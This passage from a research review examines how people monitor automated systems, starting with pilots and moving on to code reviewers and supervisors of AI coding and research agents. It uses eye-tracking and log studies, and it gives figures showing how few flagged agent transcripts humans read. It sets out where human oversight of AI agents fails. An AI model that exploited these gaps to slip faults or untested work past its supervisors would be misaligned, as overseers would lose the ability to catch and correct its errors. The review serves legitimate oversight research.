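They suggest that the right control action may be the gold standard, because a pilot who takes it has probably looked, noticed and understood. This is convincing only if the action is specific to the problem. A pilot who always selects VNAV PTH before descending would pass the test even without noticing VNAV ALT. A failure to act is even harder to interpret, because the pilot could have failed at any stage.

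Combining the measures can show where it broke down. Suppose a pilot does not correct VNAV ALT:

1. Check that the eye tracker was working, then check whether the pilot looked at the label in time. If not, the pilot probably failed to look.
2. If the pilot did look, hide the display soon afterwards and ask which mode it showed. A wrong answer suggests that the pilot looked without registering it, although they may also have forgotten.
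3. If the answer is right, ask what the aircraft will do when it reaches the point of descent. A wrong answer means that the pilot registered the mode but did not grasp its meaning.
4. If that answer is also right, ask why the pilot has not acted. They may be planning to change the mode later, or may think that the other pilot is responsible.

The questions would alert the pilot to the fault, so an evaluator can use this sequence only once per fault. The sequence also works better in a simulator than in a real aircraft.

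*The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance* (Billman, Mumaw and colleagues, 2021), by some of the same researchers, shows why the distinction matters for training. The study tested 19 airline first officers in a simulator before and after about an hour of training. The training taught them to predict what the aircraft should do next and look for evidence for or against the prediction, but did not teach them where to look. The researchers scored the pilots on 15 challenges, such as meeting a height restriction, based mainly on what they did.

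Pilots successfully handled 80 challenges before the training and 103 after it. Every pilot took the second test after the training, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Despite the improvement, an initial inspection of the gaze data found no difference between the two sessions. An evaluator with only the eye-tracking data might have concluded that the pilots had learned nothing.

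Billman and colleagues also compared successful and unsuccessful pilots on four challenges in which one display seemed especially relevant. The successful pilots appeared to spend more time on the relevant display and to adapt their looking more to each challenge. The groups were small, with only a handful of unsuccessful pilots on some challenges. On one challenge, the unsuccessful pilots moved the flap lever as soon as the other pilot asked, without waiting for the aircraft to reach a safe speed. This ended the challenge early, so the recorded gaps between their looks at the main displays were very short, in some cases zero. They would have seemed unusually attentive if judged by those gaps alone.

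## Where people look when they review code and supervise coding agents

In a code review, someone checks a proposed change to a program before accepting it. As AI agents write more of the code, review makes up more of the human's job. Code review is harder to study with an eye tracker than instrument monitoring is, because the critical item may be a single unmarked character in a file of several hundred lines. It doesn't move or flash, and a faulty line usually looks much like a correct one.

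### Assigning gaze to lines of code

An instrument stays in one place, but a line of code moves whenever the reader scrolls. The recording software therefore has to combine the gaze point with the scroll position:

line number = s + ⌊(y − y₀) / h⌋ + 1

Here s is the number of lines scrolled off the top, y is the gaze point's distance from the top of the screen, y₀ is where the text begins, h is the line height, and the brackets mean rounding down. If the text begins at pixel 100, each line is 25 pixels high and the reader has scrolled past 40 lines, a gaze point at pixel 510 falls on line 57. *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement* (Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues, 2006) described a system that worked this way. Newer software can also identify the word and function the person was looking at, and *gazel* (Fakhoury, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes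 a tool that keeps track of the code while someone edits it.

This bookkeeping can be almost perfect and still give the wrong line, because the recorded gaze point may be wrong. Shamy and Feitelson, in *Identifying Lines and Interpreting Vertical Jumps in Eye Tracking Studies*, tested this by asking 17 students to look for particular letters in one line of a short English text, so the researchers knew which line each student should have been looking at. For most students, the recorded fixations were too high, sometimes by a considerable margin, and for a few they were too low. Even after correcting each person's average error, the researchers concluded that reliably identifying the line might require unnaturally large fonts and spacing.

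Laboratory trackers typically have an error of half a degree, which shifts the recorded position of a look by about one line of ordinary code. At the students' distance from the screen, about 69 centimetres, lines would have to be a degree apart to tolerate that error. With ordinary spacing, that requires a font of about 28 points. Few programmers work with text that large, and it would greatly reduce how much code fits on the screen.

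The students also kept looking back at the question and rechecking that they had the right line, although they only had to find or count letters. Programmers make similar jumps when they read code, so a return to a line may mean that the reader is checking their place rather than that they have noticed something suspicious.

### The first scan

Uwano and colleagues' study is now mainly of historical interest, but it introduced a measure that later researchers adopted. Five graduate students reviewed six C programs of 12 to 23 lines, with up to five minutes to find the single logical defect in each. The researchers discarded three recordings with too much missing data, leaving 27 reviews.

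Uwano and colleagues found that students reviewing code tended to read the whole program briefly from top to bottom, then concentrate on particular parts. In the first 30% of the review, the students looked at 72.8% of the lines. The researchers defined the first scan as the time it took to read 80% of the non-blank lines. Reviewers who spent too little time on this scan tended to take longer to find the defect.

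Because the scan counts towards the total time, a slower scan should lengthen the review unless it saves time later, perhaps by showing the reviewer which parts to suspect. But with five students and such short programs, the result may reflect individual differences. A longer scan also may not always be better, since later research found that experts had shorter scan times than novices and still performed better.

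*GazePrinter* (Kuang, Söderberg and colleagues, 2026) instead used experts' reading as a guide, showing novices where experts had looked in an unfamiliar codebase. In an experiment with 40 novices, those who saw the experts' gaze followed a path through the files closer to that of the experts. The tasks tested how well novices understood the code, so the study doesn't show whether seeing experts' gaze would help them find more defects.

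Reviewers' eyes also respond to features that have little to do with whether the code works. *Effects of Coding Norm Violations on Visual Effort* reports that programmers made more and longer fixations on code after researchers had introduced problems such as poor readability. Misused capital letters and declarations attracted the most attention. A 2024 study by Park and colleagues found that logical correctness made no difference to total review time. Tidy code that does the wrong thing is therefore a problem for reviewers, because it lacks the cues that attract the eye.

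### What happens when code carries an AI label

Reviewers may look at code differently if they know that an AI wrote it. Researchers can test this by showing people the same code with different labels saying who wrote it, so that any difference in looking cannot come from the code itself.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations each review four Python files of about 77 lines. The code came from two open-source projects and predated ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, but the researchers labelled some segments as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each of the seven segments, which were 2 to 25 lines long, had the label for some participants but not for others.

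People looked longer at labelled code. The researchers' main statistical estimate was about 39% more fixation time, with a plausible range of 9% to 75%, but the effect varied between segments. On one six-line segment, the label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15 seconds. On a more complex 25-line segment, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. It made little difference on segments that people could review quickly. Tracking errors may have hidden an effect on the shortest segments, because two lines of code are hardly larger than the likely error.

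Saccades were almost the same length with and without the label. The estimated difference was 1%, with a range from 7% shorter to 11% longer. Khojah and colleagues treat short saccades as a sign of thorough, line-by-line reading, and conclude that people spent more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. This conclusion is too strong, because someone who reads a function twice makes saccades of about the same length as someone who reads it once, but spends twice as long on it. Counting how many lines people read, and how often they returned to them, would have been a better test of thoroughness.

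It is also unclear how much of the extra time came from believing that an AI had written the code. The editor highlighted the whole segment, which attracts the eye, and the label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, which gave reviewers something to compare the code with. Fourteen participants said they had used the prompt. Some treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between it and the code, while others read it first to learn what the code was for.

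Twenty of the 32 participants said that the label had not changed how they reviewed. Others said they had been more careful. The researchers had put faults into both labelled and unlabelled code but did not score whether anyone found them, and they told participants that they would not be assessed. The study therefore cannot show whether being more careful or looking more helped participants find faults.

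### Whether more looking meant better reviewing

Three other studies changed what people knew about the code and also measured how well they did.

In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) asked ten students to accept or reject six patches, small code changes meant to fix a bug. Each student saw three patches labelled as written by a human programmer and three labelled as generated by an automated repair tool. The researchers assigned the labels at random, regardless of each patch's real source.

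Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, had 28 people, mostly students, repair three Java programs containing code from GitHub Copilot. The researchers had chosen prompts that led Copilot to make errors, such as giving a lion feathers in a program for managing a zoo. They told half the participants that Copilot had written the code. Of the other 14, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised this.

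*An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) reports results for labels giving a patch's priority and its author's seniority. The study did not test an AI label, although a stray sentence and a caption refer to a comparison between Copilot and a human peer. The results are still a useful comparison because they show whether a label unrelated to AI can also change how people look at code. The 37 students reviewed patches for the same six bugs as Bertram and colleagues' participants.

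| Study | Comparison | Looking | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertram and colleagues | Machine label or human label | 353 or 339 fixations per review, not a significant difference | 65% or 60% correct, not a significant difference |
| Tang and colleagues | Told or not told about Copilot | 254 or 207 seconds of fixation per task | 58% or 45% of bugs fixed |
| Yabesi and colleagues | High or low priority | 271 or 236 seconds of fixation per review | 70% or 63% correct, not a significant difference |
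| Khojah and colleagues | AI label or no label | Up to 60% more fixation time with the label | Not scored |

Only Tang and colleagues found that the group that looked longer also did significantly better. The people told about Copilot did better on eight of the 12 bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. But they also used Copilot more while making repairs, about 11 times per task compared with 6, which may have helped them fix more bugs. The evidence is not strong, because each group had only 14 people and the p-value for the difference in bugs fixed was 0.042.

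The other two studies could easily have missed a real improvement. Bertram and colleagues had about 30 reviews for each label, so even a 20-percentage-point difference in accuracy would probably not have been statistically significant. Yabesi and colleagues had 222 reviews in total, which may have been too few to reliably detect a difference of about 13 points. Their high-priority label, which did not involve AI, increased fixation time by 15%, so some of the extra looking in the AI studies may also be a general response to any sign that the code deserves care.

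Attention can also shift without changing total looking time. Students in the study by Bertram and colleagues spent almost the same time on patches labeled as machine-written (348 seconds) as on those labeled as human-written (350 seconds). But they looked more at the tests when the patch was labeled as machine-written, and more at the code when it was labeled as human-written. However, the paper reports F(1, 5) = 2.149 and p < 0.05 for the overall shift in attention, and that F value with those degrees of freedom would give a p-value of about 0.2.

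Even if the shift is real, it may not improve reviews of machine-written code. Bertram and colleagues point out that automated repair tools often produce patches that pass the available tests without properly fixing the problem. A reviewer who studies those tests closely may learn only that the patch passes them.

Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review*, used eye tracking and brain imaging, and also found that reviews depended on the code's apparent author, even when its quality was the same. According to Tang and colleagues, Huang's participants were less likely to accept changes from machines. Bertram and colleagues' participants accepted 60% of patches labeled as machine-written and 52% of those labeled as human-written, but the difference was not significant. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a machine label makes people more suspicious.

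Measures of how long people look are also hard to compare between studies. The average fixation lasted about a quarter of a second in Bertram and colleagues' study and about two-thirds of a second in Yabesi and colleagues', although students in both studies reviewed patches for the same bugs. Differences in equipment or software settings are a more likely explanation than such a large difference between the two groups of students.

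### Supervising an agent that makes silent mistakes

The most informative study of people supervising a coding agent, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), scored what participants found as well as where they looked. It began with interviews of 12 regular AI users. One said they would watch YouTube while the agent worked. Another looked at little of what the agent was doing "unless it is not working".

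The researchers then gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and recorded their gaze with smart glasses. Participants asked an agent to write a function, and it edited the file directly. They could read and change the code, run it with their own examples or ask the agent questions. Before they could hand in the work, their code had to pass automatic checks, which the researchers had warned them covered only basic functionality.

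Each participant had two tasks in which the agent's code was correct, two in which it failed the checks, and two in which it contained a silent defect (a seeded fault that the checks did not catch). Participants resolved the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results.

One task, called Billing, was to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds. The agent's code ignored refunds, so if a member paid $50 and got it all back, the code gave a total of $50 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this fault. The participant had to think of testing a refund or notice the mistake in the code.

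Dissanayake and colleagues used people's messages, tests and edits to work out how far each review got.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | What happened in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Had a silent defect | 71 | – |
| Checked beyond the automatic checks | 65 | 6 relied on those checks alone |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 23 had only general checks, and 2 defects were resolved by another route |
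| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 involved a different risk |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 participants did not understand what the evidence showed |
| Resolved the defect | 26 | 4 recognised defects remained |

The two defects resolved by another route bring the total to 28. The largest loss came when people chose what to check. They did something extra in 92% of tasks, but often they reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its work. When they checked a relevant requirement, they usually produced revealing evidence, and with that evidence they usually recognised the defect.

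The failures came at different levels of situation awareness. In 34 of the 43 unresolved tasks, the person never produced a result that would have exposed the defect, although they could have read the faulty code. In five others, the result was available but the person did not recognise what it meant. The published analysis does not show whether they failed to register the wrong output or read it correctly without realising that it was wrong.

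In the hardest task, the program had to merge overlapping class times but keep back-to-back classes separate. The agent had added one character, writing "<=" instead of "<", so a class ending at ten would be merged with one starting at ten. Only one of the 12 people given this defect resolved it, compared with nine of 12 for Billing. Someone could read the faulty line and understand the symbol but still miss the defect if they didn't think about back-to-back classes.

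Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success.

### Confidence, repetition and visible failures

Participants were usually confident when they missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 unresolved tasks (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect. It hardly changed in the second half of the session, after the researchers had shown them which of their first three solutions were wrong.

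People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing a person with themselves. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on average, for the one they resolved. People who generally gave high ratings did not check more than people who generally gave low ones, so a supervisor's rating means little without a record of their usual ratings.

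Participants resolved 28% of defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They made additional checks in about 91% to 92% of tasks in both rounds, but the share of tasks in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Counting only whether people checked would therefore have missed the improvement. Practice, the feedback and the expectation of another trap could all have contributed.

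A visible failure may also have briefly made people more careful. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed the automatic checks, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so these results justify a larger experiment but don't show how quickly vigilance fades.

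### Why the gaze rates were uninformative

The 16 people who resolved one defect and missed the other made 7.4 more fixations a minute when they succeeded. The difference was reversed across all tasks, where people made 147 fixations a minute when they resolved the defect and 167 when they missed it. They also made fewer and shorter saccades when they resolved it.

Both results can be true if people differ in their usual fixation rate. Suppose one programmer makes 145 fixations a minute when missing a defect and 152 when resolving one, while another makes 170 and 177. If the first resolves three out of four defects and the second resolves one out of four, the average rate is 158 for resolved defects and 164 for missed ones, even though each programmer makes seven more fixations a minute when resolving a defect.

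When Dissanayake and colleagues accounted for repeated measurements, task duration and task order, the link within individuals between fixation rate and resolving a defect remained uncertain. The odds ratio was 1.67, where 1 means no relationship, but its 95% interval ran from 0.87 to 3.22. Heart and breathing measures did not distinguish resolved from unresolved defects either.

These results provide little evidence about whether looking at the right code helps, because the researchers analysed general rates and not looks at the faulty lines. A person can make 150 fixations a minute on a function with no defects. A direct test would need an area of interest around each defect, and that area would have to move as the participant scrolled and the agent rewrote the file. Eye-tracking glasses may not be accurate enough to do this for ordinary lines of code. A larger area, such as the whole function,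 would be of little use here because each task involved only one function.

### Time spent before and after finding a defect

Time on the task had a much stronger link with success. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They also spent a larger share of their time on the successful tasks not typing, 62% compared with 43%. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that participants may have been reading or thinking during these pauses.

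Some of the extra time may be a result of finding the defect, so it isn't enough to conclude that people should spend longer reviewing. Someone who notices that refunds are missing still has to correct the code, run it again and check the new version, while someone who notices nothing can hand in the work. If finding a defect adds four minutes of repair and retesting, only one of the five extra minutes came before the discovery, and a supervisor who stayed longer without a better idea of what to test might gain very little.

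Comparisons between tasks also don't support setting a minimum review time. Participants averaged 6.1 minutes on Billing, where they resolved most of the defects, and 8.7 minutes on the class-times task, where they missed nearly all of them.

Khojah and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. Longer looks may have helped them find the bugs, but people also keep looking at a bug after they find it. To separate these two explanations, researchers would need to ask people to report a bug as soon as they recognise it, and count only the looks before the report. They could then compare these with looks over the same length of time by people who missed the bug.

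## Viewing, scrolling and cursor records in place of eye tracking

Few workplaces will fit an eye tracker to every desk, but ordinary software can produce other kinds of attention trace, meaning any record of what a person looked at, opened, scrolled to or stayed on. A code review tool can log which files a reviewer opened, and a dashboard can log which panels a user displayed and which queries they ran. These logs cost little to collect and cover months of real work instead of an hour in a laboratory. However, an analyst using them has to infer that the person looked at what was on the screen, in addition to inferring, as with gaze data, that the person perceived it.

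### What each record establishes

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File opened | Someone using that account opened the file | Which parts they displayed or read |
| Text on screen | These lines were visible for this long | Which lines the person looked at, or whether they were at the desk |
| Scroll position | How far and how fast they moved through the text, and whether they went back | Whether they read what went past |
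| Cursor position | Where the pointer was | Where the eyes were, except around a click |
| Pause | The person did not touch the mouse or keyboard | Whether they were reading, thinking or absent |
| Time before approval | The longest the review can have taken | How much of that time went on reviewing |
| Search or query | What the person wanted to find, and what came back | Whether they read the result or understood it |

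Like gaze data, these records are better evidence against perception than for it. A supervisor who never displayed a log did not read it in that program, though they may have read it in another one or heard about it from a colleague. Time on screen also sets an upper limit on reading time. If someone approves a 400-line change that was on their screen for 20 seconds, they would have had to read 20 lines a second to finish it, so they must have left most of it unread. If it was on screen for 20 minutes, they may have read every line or been away from their desk.

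Queries are better evidence of a person's thinking than most of these records, because the person has to decide what to look for. Someone who filters a list of experiments for failed runs has evidently considered that some may have failed. But an empty result can wrongly reassure them that none did, for example if they misspelt the search term.

### How closely the cursor follows the eyes

The most detailed comparisons of gaze with a substitute come from web search. *User See, User Point* (Huang, White and Buscher, 2012) analysed the gaze and cursor positions of 36 people who each completed 32 search tasks. The eye tracker was accurate to about 16 pixels, so the much larger distances in the table are mostly real separations between gaze and cursor.

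| What the cursor was doing | Share of time | Median distance from gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Staying still for at least a second | 58.8% | 233 pixels |
| Moving around the page | 32.9% | 167 pixels |
| Following a line of text | 2.5% | 150 pixels |
| Moving in the second before a click | 5.7% | 77 pixels |
| Clicking | – | 74 pixels |

Three lines of text on these pages took up about 50 pixels. A vertical distance of 233 pixels between cursor and gaze would therefore be about 14 lines, and even the 74 pixels at a click would be more than four. A click is good evidence that someone looked at a large button, but not that they read a particular line beside it.

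The cursor also lagged behind gaze. The two matched best when each gaze position was compared with the cursor position 700 milliseconds later, and nobody's cursor led their eyes. Some people kept the cursor within about 130 pixels of their gaze on average, while others were about 280 pixels away. Neither age nor gender significantly explained these differences, so an analyst cannot easily correct for them without recording each person's gaze.

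Huang and colleagues then tried to predict gaze from the cursor's position, how long it had been still, how long the page had been open and where the cursor went next. They tested the model on each person after fitting it to the other 35. The typical error fell from 237 pixels to 181. Most of the improvement was horizontal. The vertical error, which affects whether the model can identify the line a person is looking at, fell only from 145 pixels to 130, or from about nine lines to eight.

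Huang, White and Dumais had analyzed the same recordings earlier, in *No Clicks, No Problem*, and concluded that cursor position was closely related to gaze, with an average distance of 178 pixels between them. But in *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements on Search Engine Results*, Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva (2025) found an average distance of 373 pixels when 47 people chose products from 2,776 pages of shopping results. The pages and tasks were different, so a distance measured on one kind of page may not apply to another. Neither study used logs or code.

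Coarser measures of attention are easier to predict from mouse movements. Latifzadeh and colleagues trained models to predict whether an advertisement had received more than the median share of a person's looking time. The best F1 scores were 93% for text advertisements among the results and 73% for product advertisements. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that were right with the share of actual positives the model found. About half the pages counted as positive, so always predicting "yes" would have scored about 67%, which makes the 73% less impressive. The product advertisement model still ranked pages by attention clearly better than chance. The model also received each advertisement's position and size, so it may partly have learned where people usually look. The researchers split the data by page, so the same people could appear in both training and testing.

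### Time on screen and time spent reading

The viewport is the part of a document that is visible on the screen. A window 1,000 pixels high with 25-pixel lines shows 40 lines, and the scroll position determines which 40. Software that stores the scroll position and window size whenever either changes can later calculate how long each line was visible.

In *Towards Better Measurement of Attention and Satisfaction in Mobile Search*, Lagun, Hsieh and colleagues compared this record with gaze on a phone, using data from 24 people. How long a search result was visible correlated at 0.7 with how long people looked at it, so visible time accounted for about half of the variation in looking time. Some of this correlation was unavoidable, because people cannot look at a result that is off the screen.

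The phone showed only three or four results at a time, and people looked mostly at the top half of the screen. A desktop monitor may show 40 lines of code and several panels at once, so visible time is probably a weaker measure of attention to any one of them. Longer viewing can also be a sign of dissatisfaction. When the phone displayed a direct answer to the search, people who scrolled past it and spent longer further down the page tended to be less satisfied with it.

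A refinement is to divide the visible time unevenly. If 40 lines stay on screen for 60 seconds, an equal split gives each line 1.5 seconds. If people typically spend three times as long on a line in the upper half of the screen as on one in the lower half, each upper line gets 2.25 seconds and each lower line 0.75. Grusky, Jahani and colleagues (2017) developed three models of this general kind in *Modeling Sub-Document Attention Using Viewport Time*, drawing on earlier eye-tracking research, and applied them to 1.2 million sessions on a news site. They checked the results against known differences in reading speed between languages. This is a sensible test of averages over many readers, but a model could pass it and still be wrong about whether a particular person read a particular paragraph.

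The time a passage is visible also does not show how someone read it. In *Reading Detection in Real-time*, Kelton, Wei and colleagues (2019) report that a careful reader's eyes move along each line and drop slightly to the next, while a skimmer's make less regular jumps and occasional large leaps down the page. If the whole passage fits on the screen, a careful reader and a skimmer can leave the same scroll record. *Getting the Most from Eye-Tracking* (2023) describes a compromise for email newsletters. It uses a modest amount of eye-tracking data to train models that estimate from browser logs whether someone read, skimmed or skipped each item. A company could do the same with its own dashboards, although the model might need new gaze data whenever the layout changed.

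The acceptable error depends on the purpose. Buscher, van Elst and Dengel (2009), in *Segment-level display time as implicit feedback*, compared display time with eye tracking in 32 people as ways to personalise search results. Huang and colleagues cite work by Buscher in which scrolling and viewport records could be as effective as gaze for improving searches. A search engine can misjudge several paragraphs and still infer a person's interests, but when someone is checking whether a supervisor saw one critical item, a single error gives the wrong answer.

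Software for reading CT scans can record which slices were on screen and for how long, but not where the radiologist looked. In the gorilla experiment, a log like this would have shown that the radiologists who missed the gorilla had the slices containing it on screen for several seconds. Only the eye tracker could show which of them had looked at it. Hospital access logs, which record who opened a patient's file, are less detailed. They can show that a doctor opened a page of test results, but not whether the doctor noticed the abnormal result.

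### File order and code review

Code review tools usually list changed files alphabetically, which lets researchers study attention using ordinary work records. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests (sets of proposed code changes) from 138 open-source Java projects. Files nearer the end of the list received fewer comments (rank correlation −0.20). The relationship remained after the researchers accounted for the size of the change, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test.

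However, comments are a sparse record of attention. Only 26,685 of the pull requests, about 12%, had any review comments. For the rest, the absence of comments could mean either a careful review that found nothing or no review.

Fregnan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 106 developers reviewed five short files in an online tool. The first and last files each contained a seeded fault, and the researchers swapped the two files for about half the participants. One fault kept customers at membership level 2 from getting the 10% discount described in the documentation. The other was a missing "break" statement, which doubled the shipping cost to the UK.

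| Seeded fault | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of detecting the discount fault were 34/22 in the first file and 18/32 in the last, a fall of 64%. The difference for the missing "break" was not statistically significant. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that reviewers can recognise a missing "break" as a familiar pattern but have to compare the code with its documentation to find the discount fault. If so, how long a reviewer needs to view a file depends on the fault, and no single minimum time will suit every file.

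The tool also logged which files were on screen. The first file was visible for an average of 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09. This is consistent with reviewers giving later files less attention, but the paper does not report whether people who displayed a faulty file for longer were more likely to find its fault. Total review time was not significantly related to finding either fault. This is a reason not to use time before approval as a measure of review quality, at least among people who have made a serious attempt, since the researchers had already excluded anyone who spent under ten minutes and left no remarks.

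Participants' impressions could not replace the logs. When asked about the discount fault, 73% said its position had not affected whether they found it.

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) looked for the same effect in later bug fixes, using 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. The share of files whose next change was a bug fix rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for those in thirtieth. This is weak evidence that inattention let bugs through. Only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so the comparison mixes the effect of position with that of size. The researchers also identified bug fixes from words such as "fix" and "error" in developers' messages, and some of the bugs may not have existed at the time of the earlier review.

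Their results on comments are more useful here. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%, so ten additional files lowered them by roughly 60%. Yet files that later needed a fix had been slightly more likely to receive comments. Reviewers may have recognised that these files were risky without finding the bug, or commented on something else, such as style. Rahman and colleagues point out that a file with no comments may be correct, silently read or overlooked.

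### Quiet reading and busy clicking

Many logs record actions, so they favour people who do a lot with their hands. For example, the forum discussion *"Viewport" capture and utilization thereof in modeling* explains that Snowplow, a web-analytics tool, can send a signal at regular intervals while someone is on a page, but only if they have moved the mouse, scrolled or done something similar since the last signal.

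Suppose the interval is ten seconds. One supervisor reads a difficult function for three minutes without touching anything, and produces no signals. Another spends three minutes scrolling up and down the same function while talking on the phone, and produces 18. Using the signals to measure attention would wrongly rank the second supervisor as more attentive.

The cursor is often still, even in quick tasks. In Huang and colleagues' web searches, it was still for well over half the time. People supervising a coding agent spent a larger share of their time not typing on tasks where they resolved the silent defect than on tasks where they did not. A score based on activity could therefore penalise some of the most careful reviewers.

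Counting all the time on screen, by contrast, overestimates reading time because it includes time when the person has left the room. It is safer to log the visible text continuously, record inactivity separately and report a range. For the silent reader in the example, the range is zero to three minutes on the function. Narrowing that wide range requires some evidence of where the person was looking.

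### GazeAide and similar tools

A webcam can provide rough gaze data without special hardware. *SearchGazer*, by Papoutsaki, Laskey and Huang, describes software that estimates gaze in a web browser and calibrates itself as people work, assuming that they look at a target before clicking on it.

Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAide*, apply webcam tracking to code. GazeAide is an open-source research prototype from the software company JetBrains. One version is a plugin for IntelliJ, a code editor, and the other runs in a browser and also covers conversations with an AI assistant. It works as follows:

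1. The user looks at nine targets while the software fits a correction for that person. Five more targets test the result, and the software reports the error, including the vertical error compared with the height of a line.
2. During work, the software estimates gaze from the webcam image, smooths it and waits for it to settle before assigning it to a line.
3. It stores each "line visit" with its timing, the text of the line and, where available, the version of the document. A pause or a loss of tracking ends the visit.
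4. If the user wants to ask an AI assistant a question, the software gathers relevant code. It gives priority to whatever the user has selected and what is on screen. It then adds other regions with at least 200 milliseconds of accumulated viewing, most recent first, going back up to ten minutes.
5. The user can inspect and edit the question before sending it. Afterwards, a researcher can replay the visits with the text as it stood, even if the files have since changed.

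The replay would be useful for supervising coding agents, which may rewrite a file several times in an hour. If a supervisor looked at line 57 before the agent introduced a fault there, an ordinary log of line numbers would suggest that they had viewed the faulty line, but the saved text would show that the line was still correct when they viewed it.

The 200-millisecond minimum only determines which regions can accompany a question. Meeting it doesn't show that a supervisor read the region, because a single ordinary fixation is long enough, while even a ten-word comment takes two and a half seconds to read at 240 words a minute. The selection also keeps at most eight regions, so anyone investigating what a supervisor saw should use the full list of visits.

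Albarazi and colleagues state that visits "estimate exposure, not fixations or understanding". Nobody has yet tested how accurately the tool identifies lines during natural reading, and the paper reports no study with participants. Laboratory trackers have difficulty separating adjacent lines, so a webcam is unlikely to do it reliably. The calibration report lets a researcher check this in advance. If the vertical error is three lines, records of individual lines mean little, but the researcher may still be able to tell which of two long functions someone was looking at.

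GazeAide can also use the mouse pointer in place of the webcam. The web search studies suggest that pointer recordings will often misidentify the line a person is looking at. The software labels these recordings so that analysts can separate them from webcam data. GazeAide's task recordings contain neither video nor a continuous record of raw gaze. This protects privacy, but it prevents anyone from later rerunning the analysis with different smoothing or larger areas of interest to check a conclusion.

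Some of its display options could affect what people notice. One fades blocks of code the user has already viewed and restores them when the user looks back. This may help someone find parts they skipped. But if they looked at a fault without perceiving it, the fading makes a second look less likely. Radiology residents improved with the opposite kind of feedback, which directed them back to places they had looked at for a long time.

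Other developer tools use gaze to estimate how hard someone is finding the code. In *GazeCopilot* (Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis, 2025), 25 developers read badly written code while software measured their fixations, saccades and pupil size. If the average fixation exceeded 241 milliseconds, for instance, the software sent GitHub Copilot a prompt to improve the code, which noted that the developer had shown signs of deep processing. Developers understood the resulting code better than code they had improved with their own prompts. These averages may help an assistant decide what to simplify, but they do not record which lines the developer looked at, so they cannot show whether the developer attended to a critical item.

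## Testing whether AI-research supervisors attend to what matters

A log of what appeared on someone's screen can test their attention only if someone has decided which parts mattered. This is fairly easy on a flight deck, because the same few instruments matter on every flight. It is harder when AI agents do research, because they produce different material every day and far more than anyone can read.

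No published study appears to have recorded what supervisors of AI-run research look at and compared it with what they needed to see. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that developers of such systems often cite a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without specifying what that person verifies, what information they see or how anyone tracks their accuracy. The test described below is therefore a proposal.

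### The material and its volume

The most detailed record of an agent's work is its log, which lists the files it searched and read, its edits, the commands it ran and their output. Kawamoto, Higo and Kula (2026), in *Agent ATO*, ran the same coding agent ten times on the same bug. In one run, the agent tested its code after each round of edits, while in another it attempted a similar repair but never tested it. The raw log has no line recording this omission, so a supervisor could read every word and still not notice it. The paper's tool displays each log as a coloured timeline, which makes the missing tests easy to see, though the researchers have not yet compared using the tool with reading the raw log.

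Supervisors can rarely read every word. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites company figures showing that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 of the agents' transcripts a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve a single mathematical problem. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need about 4,000 years to get through what those agents wrote.

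Supervisors rely on result tables, dashboards and summaries, many of which the agents wrote themselves. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) describes a dashboard for large collections of AI-generated papers. The dashboard uses the papers, reviewers' comments and scores, not the system that produced them. A supervisor could study such a dashboard carefully and never see a fault that appears only in the code.

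### How people oversee agents now

The best evidence on everyday oversight comes from software developers. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. The developers rarely watched their agents work and did most of their checking afterwards, using shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done and passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and they skimmed for anything that looked odd. They also tended to trust the agent when it used technology they did not know, which is when they were least able to catch its mistakes.

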